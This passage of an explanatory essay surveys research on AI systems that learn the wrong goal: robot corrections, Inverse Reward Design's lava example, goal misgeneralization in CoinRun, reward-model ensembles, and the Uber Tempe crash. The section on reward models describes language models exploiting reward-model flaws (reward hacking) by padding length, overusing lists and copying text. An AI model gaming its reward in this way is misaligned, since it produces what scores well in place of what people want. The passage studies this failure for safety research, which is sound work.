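Bobu and colleagues catch this by asking whether the push was an efficient way to change the features on the list. Let $u$ be the person's push, $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and $k$ the number of joints. Their estimate of the confidence parameter is

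$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

For example, a person's push on an arm with seven joints might have a squared size of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, the person pushed almost straight towards the table, and $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, most of her effort went in some other direction, $\hat\beta$ is 0.39, and the robot learns little or nothing from the push.

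To find out which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people and computed $\hat\beta$ with different features removed from the robot's list. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). This calibration resembles practising on withheld classes, because the researchers knew what each person meant and could choose what to leave out. Pushes about a different kind of goal might give different values.

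The user study compared this method with the usual rule on four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the robot's list included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Twelve people who had never used the robot did all four tasks with both methods. The researchers showed them the path to teach so that everyone had the same goal.

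When the feature was missing, the new method left the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and the learned weights shifted significantly less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was on the list, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584). In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method but no clear difference in how well the robot completed or understood the task. The paper gives p = 0.0046 for the difference in unintended learning, but the degrees of freedom it lists imply about 0.02.

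The study had only 12 participants, 10 of them with a technical background, and it tested cup height and angle, not distance from the body. It supports the claim that a robot can avoid learning the wrong goal when a push makes little sense under its list of goals, though the robot still does not learn what the person wanted.

### Lava, and a weight for it

A system can catch something unforeseen if its hypotheses can differ about it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe Alice, who designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps with dirt, grass and a target, so her reward function leaves out lava. If the robot takes this reward function literally, it drives straight through any lava it meets.

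Their robot treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. If $\tilde w$ are the weights that she wrote down and $w^*$ the weights that she would really endorse, they assume

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ counts the terrain along a route $\xi$ and the average is over the routes that $\tilde w$ produces on the training maps. Here $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

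Two candidates for $w^*$ that differ only in the weight on lava explain Alice's reward function equally well, because the training maps contain no lava and the lava count is therefore zero on every route. The evidence narrows down the robot's weights for dirt and grass, so its hypotheses come to agree on that terrain. The robot remains as unsure about the lava weight as it was at the start, and its hypotheses still disagree there.

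The robot also has to act on the disagreement. Suppose it samples three plausible weights for lava, −2, 0 and +1.5, and must either cross one square of lava or detour over four extra squares of grass at −0.2 each. The average weight for lava is −0.17, better than the detour's total of −0.8, so a robot that plans by the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst sampled weight, −2, so it takes the detour.

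In their simulations this robot avoided lava much more often than the literal one. It also succeeded when it had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training. Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other, so the robot went to a square that both sensors marked as the target. If lava had looked like the target to both, the readings would have matched and the robot would have had no reason to avoid it.

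Those experiments gave the robot an indicator for lava, which a designer who had forgotten about lava would not build. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain, and Alice's reward function came from samples of dirt, grass and target terrain. When her reward function was a direct function of the 50 numbers, the robot still mostly avoided lava, because reward functions that would penalise lava fitted the evidence as well as hers did.

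Results were worse for every method when Alice first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava square "target". The inference also became harder, because it had to explain behaviour on labelled terrain using rewards that depend on the raw numbers. A robot that considered only rewards for the three labels would do even worse, because all its hypotheses would give a lava square labelled "target" the full reward for a target, even if they disagreed elsewhere.

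Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the same condition for their method, which they do not expect to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids every kind of novelty, even a giant pot of gold. They expect it will be better to use the disagreement to ask the designer about uncertain cases.

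### A game agent that asks for help too late

An agent can also fail to learn the intended goal even when nobody has left it off a list. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, so reaching the coin and going to the far right earn the same reward. When researchers move the coin, the trained agent ignores it and keeps going right. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a competent agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

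In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such an agent could avoid this by asking for help. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and a second, the "expert", on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent was unsure, the expert chose its next action. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and every other outcome earned none.

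Trinh and colleagues measured uncertainty in five ways, all based on the probabilities or raw scores that the agent gave its possible actions. Because these measures come from one agent rather than from disagreement among several, the experiment does not test disagreement-based deferral directly. They used the training levels to set the thresholds for asking for help. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest action probability was below the 20th percentile of the values in training.

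Asking for help worked better than never asking, even when requests were rare, and the five measures did about equally well. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the wall at the far right, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. By the time it asked, it had usually passed the coin.

The request rates also suggest that moving the coin did not make the agent much less sure of its actions overall, since the rates would then have risen. A threshold at the 20th percentile produces requests in 20% of training steps by definition, and it produced them in very nearly 20% of steps in the new levels. The same held for the other percentiles.

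Trinh and colleagues then tried novelty detection with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map the training observations into as small a sphere as possible and treats anything far from the centre as an anomaly. It did barely better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the game's images and clearly better when applied to the agent's own features. Even with those features, though, the requests for help showed no connection with a coin in the middle of the level.

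Asking for help at random times did as well as the novelty detector and significantly better than all five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in a level, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. A test can therefore look useful compared with an agent that never asks, yet be no better than chance at choosing when to ask. Any evaluation of deferral needs a comparison with random deferral at the same rate.

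To see how much better a rule could be, they trained two policies on the test levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the expert should act. A real system would not be trained this way, so the policies indicate only what is possible. Both did far better than every other method and better than the expert playing alone, but they worked in different ways.

| Policy's input | Asks for help when the coin is present | Asks for help when the coin is absent |
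|---|---|---|
| The game's image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The agent's own features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy that saw the image asked for help when the coin appeared. The policy that saw only the agent's features asked near ledges, where coins often lay in the test levels, whether or not there was a coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin. The earlier novelty detectors for images had the same problem when their features omitted what distinguishes an unseen class. The evidence that the agent's features omit the coin is indirect, because a policy that did well by asking near ledges may have had little reason to use a faint trace of the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the agent's features would test this more directly.

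An ensemble would help here if some members had learned "reach the coin" and others "go right", since they would disagree once the coin was moved. Both goals fit the training levels equally well. But if separately trained agents all find "go right" easier to learn and drop the coin from their features, they will all run past it without disagreeing.

### Reward models that share a flaw

Developers of language models also learn goals from people. They ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict the answers. If the reward model gives the two responses rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is $1/(1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)})$. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. If the reward model has a flaw, the language model tends to learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

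An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if the members have different flaws. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea on answering users helpfully, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles accurately. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained networks five separate times. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, the 25 largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

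The models diverged once they had to choose among new responses. Given 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretrained networks picked different winners more than half the time on the first two tasks. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network were more alike, so an ensemble of them helped less. In one test on the Reddit summaries, the language model made 64 attempts and the one with the highest reward was kept. A larger reward model scored that summary higher than an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble from one pretrained network had, and 90% when an ensemble from five had.

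The ensembles did not remove five flaws that the researchers found by inspecting the trained models' responses:

- On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, against about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
- The Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The Reddit summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- The news summaries, trained for accuracy, became very short.
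- The news summaries also left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to agreement among the members, which all rewarded these habits. The evidence is a little less uniform for lists, where the 50% applies to language models trained with the ensemble and to those trained with three of its five members separately.

Their explanation is the one given earlier for classifiers, that all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and three reward models learn to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per unit of length. The mean reward for length $L$ is $1.0L$ and the standard deviation is about $0.08L$. Subtracting the standard deviation as a precaution still leaves about $0.92L$, so longer summaries always score higher. If the members voted on pairs of summaries, they would unanimously choose the longer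 one. A rule that deferred when the rewards were widely spread would eventually flag extremely long summaries, but not moderately bloated ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues, who had reported earlier in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate the problem. Eisenstein's group used real human preferences instead of synthetic ones and looked for specific flaws. However, they also measured quality with automatic models. One of their two evaluators was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, which can hide shared errors. The other was not trained on those data and revealed more reward hacking.

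Later work has concentrated on making ensembles more varied and reducing the compute they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that share one network and differ only in the last layer, ensembles that fine-tune small add-ons to a shared network, and averages of several models' parameters. The add-on ensembles protected better against reward hacking than the last-layer ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues had already noted that add-ons and parameter averaging had been used only with a shared pretrained network, a setup that gave them the smaller benefit. None of these designs corrects errors that come from the preference data, because every member learns from the same comparisons.

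### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, which was in control while an operator sat in the driver's seat. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was 49 and was walking a bicycle, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

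The investigators found that the car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the software labelled her a vehicle (Fortune, 2019). The software then changed the label several times, using vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The NTSB found that it never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Streetsblog SF, 2019). At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely (KPBS, 2019).

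The software could not represent a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, or that person's goal of crossing the road. A driving system has to predict where each road user is heading, and every goal available to the software in this case was wrong. Each time it changed the pedestrian's label, it also failed to predict her path correctly.

In the Tempe accident, though, one system gave the same person different labels within about four seconds, a sign of trouble similar to disagreement in an ensemble. The software also had a kind of "none of these" option, the label "unknown object". A rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing could have used this signal. The uncertainty in Tempe was visible but did not lead to braking in time, so the accident is not an example of an unseen class that gets the same confident wrong label.

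Handing control to a person would not necessarily have helped. KPBS reports that the Tempe police determined the operator was watching a television programme, and Streetsblog SF says she braked a full second after the impact. Deferral depends on someone being ready to take the case, and in a moving car that person has a few seconds at most.

One accident can show that a system on a public road had a gap of this kind and that such a gap can contribute to a death. It cannot show how often such gaps matter, because nobody counted the occasions on which the software changed its labels and nothing happened. It also cannot separate the causes, because the missing pedestrian goal, the changing labels, the lack of early braking and the distracted operator occurred together, with no second run in which only one of them differed. Accidents in which a car gives a person a single, steady, wrong label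 would be closer to the failure that disagreement misses, but the Tempe crash provides no evidence of how common those are.
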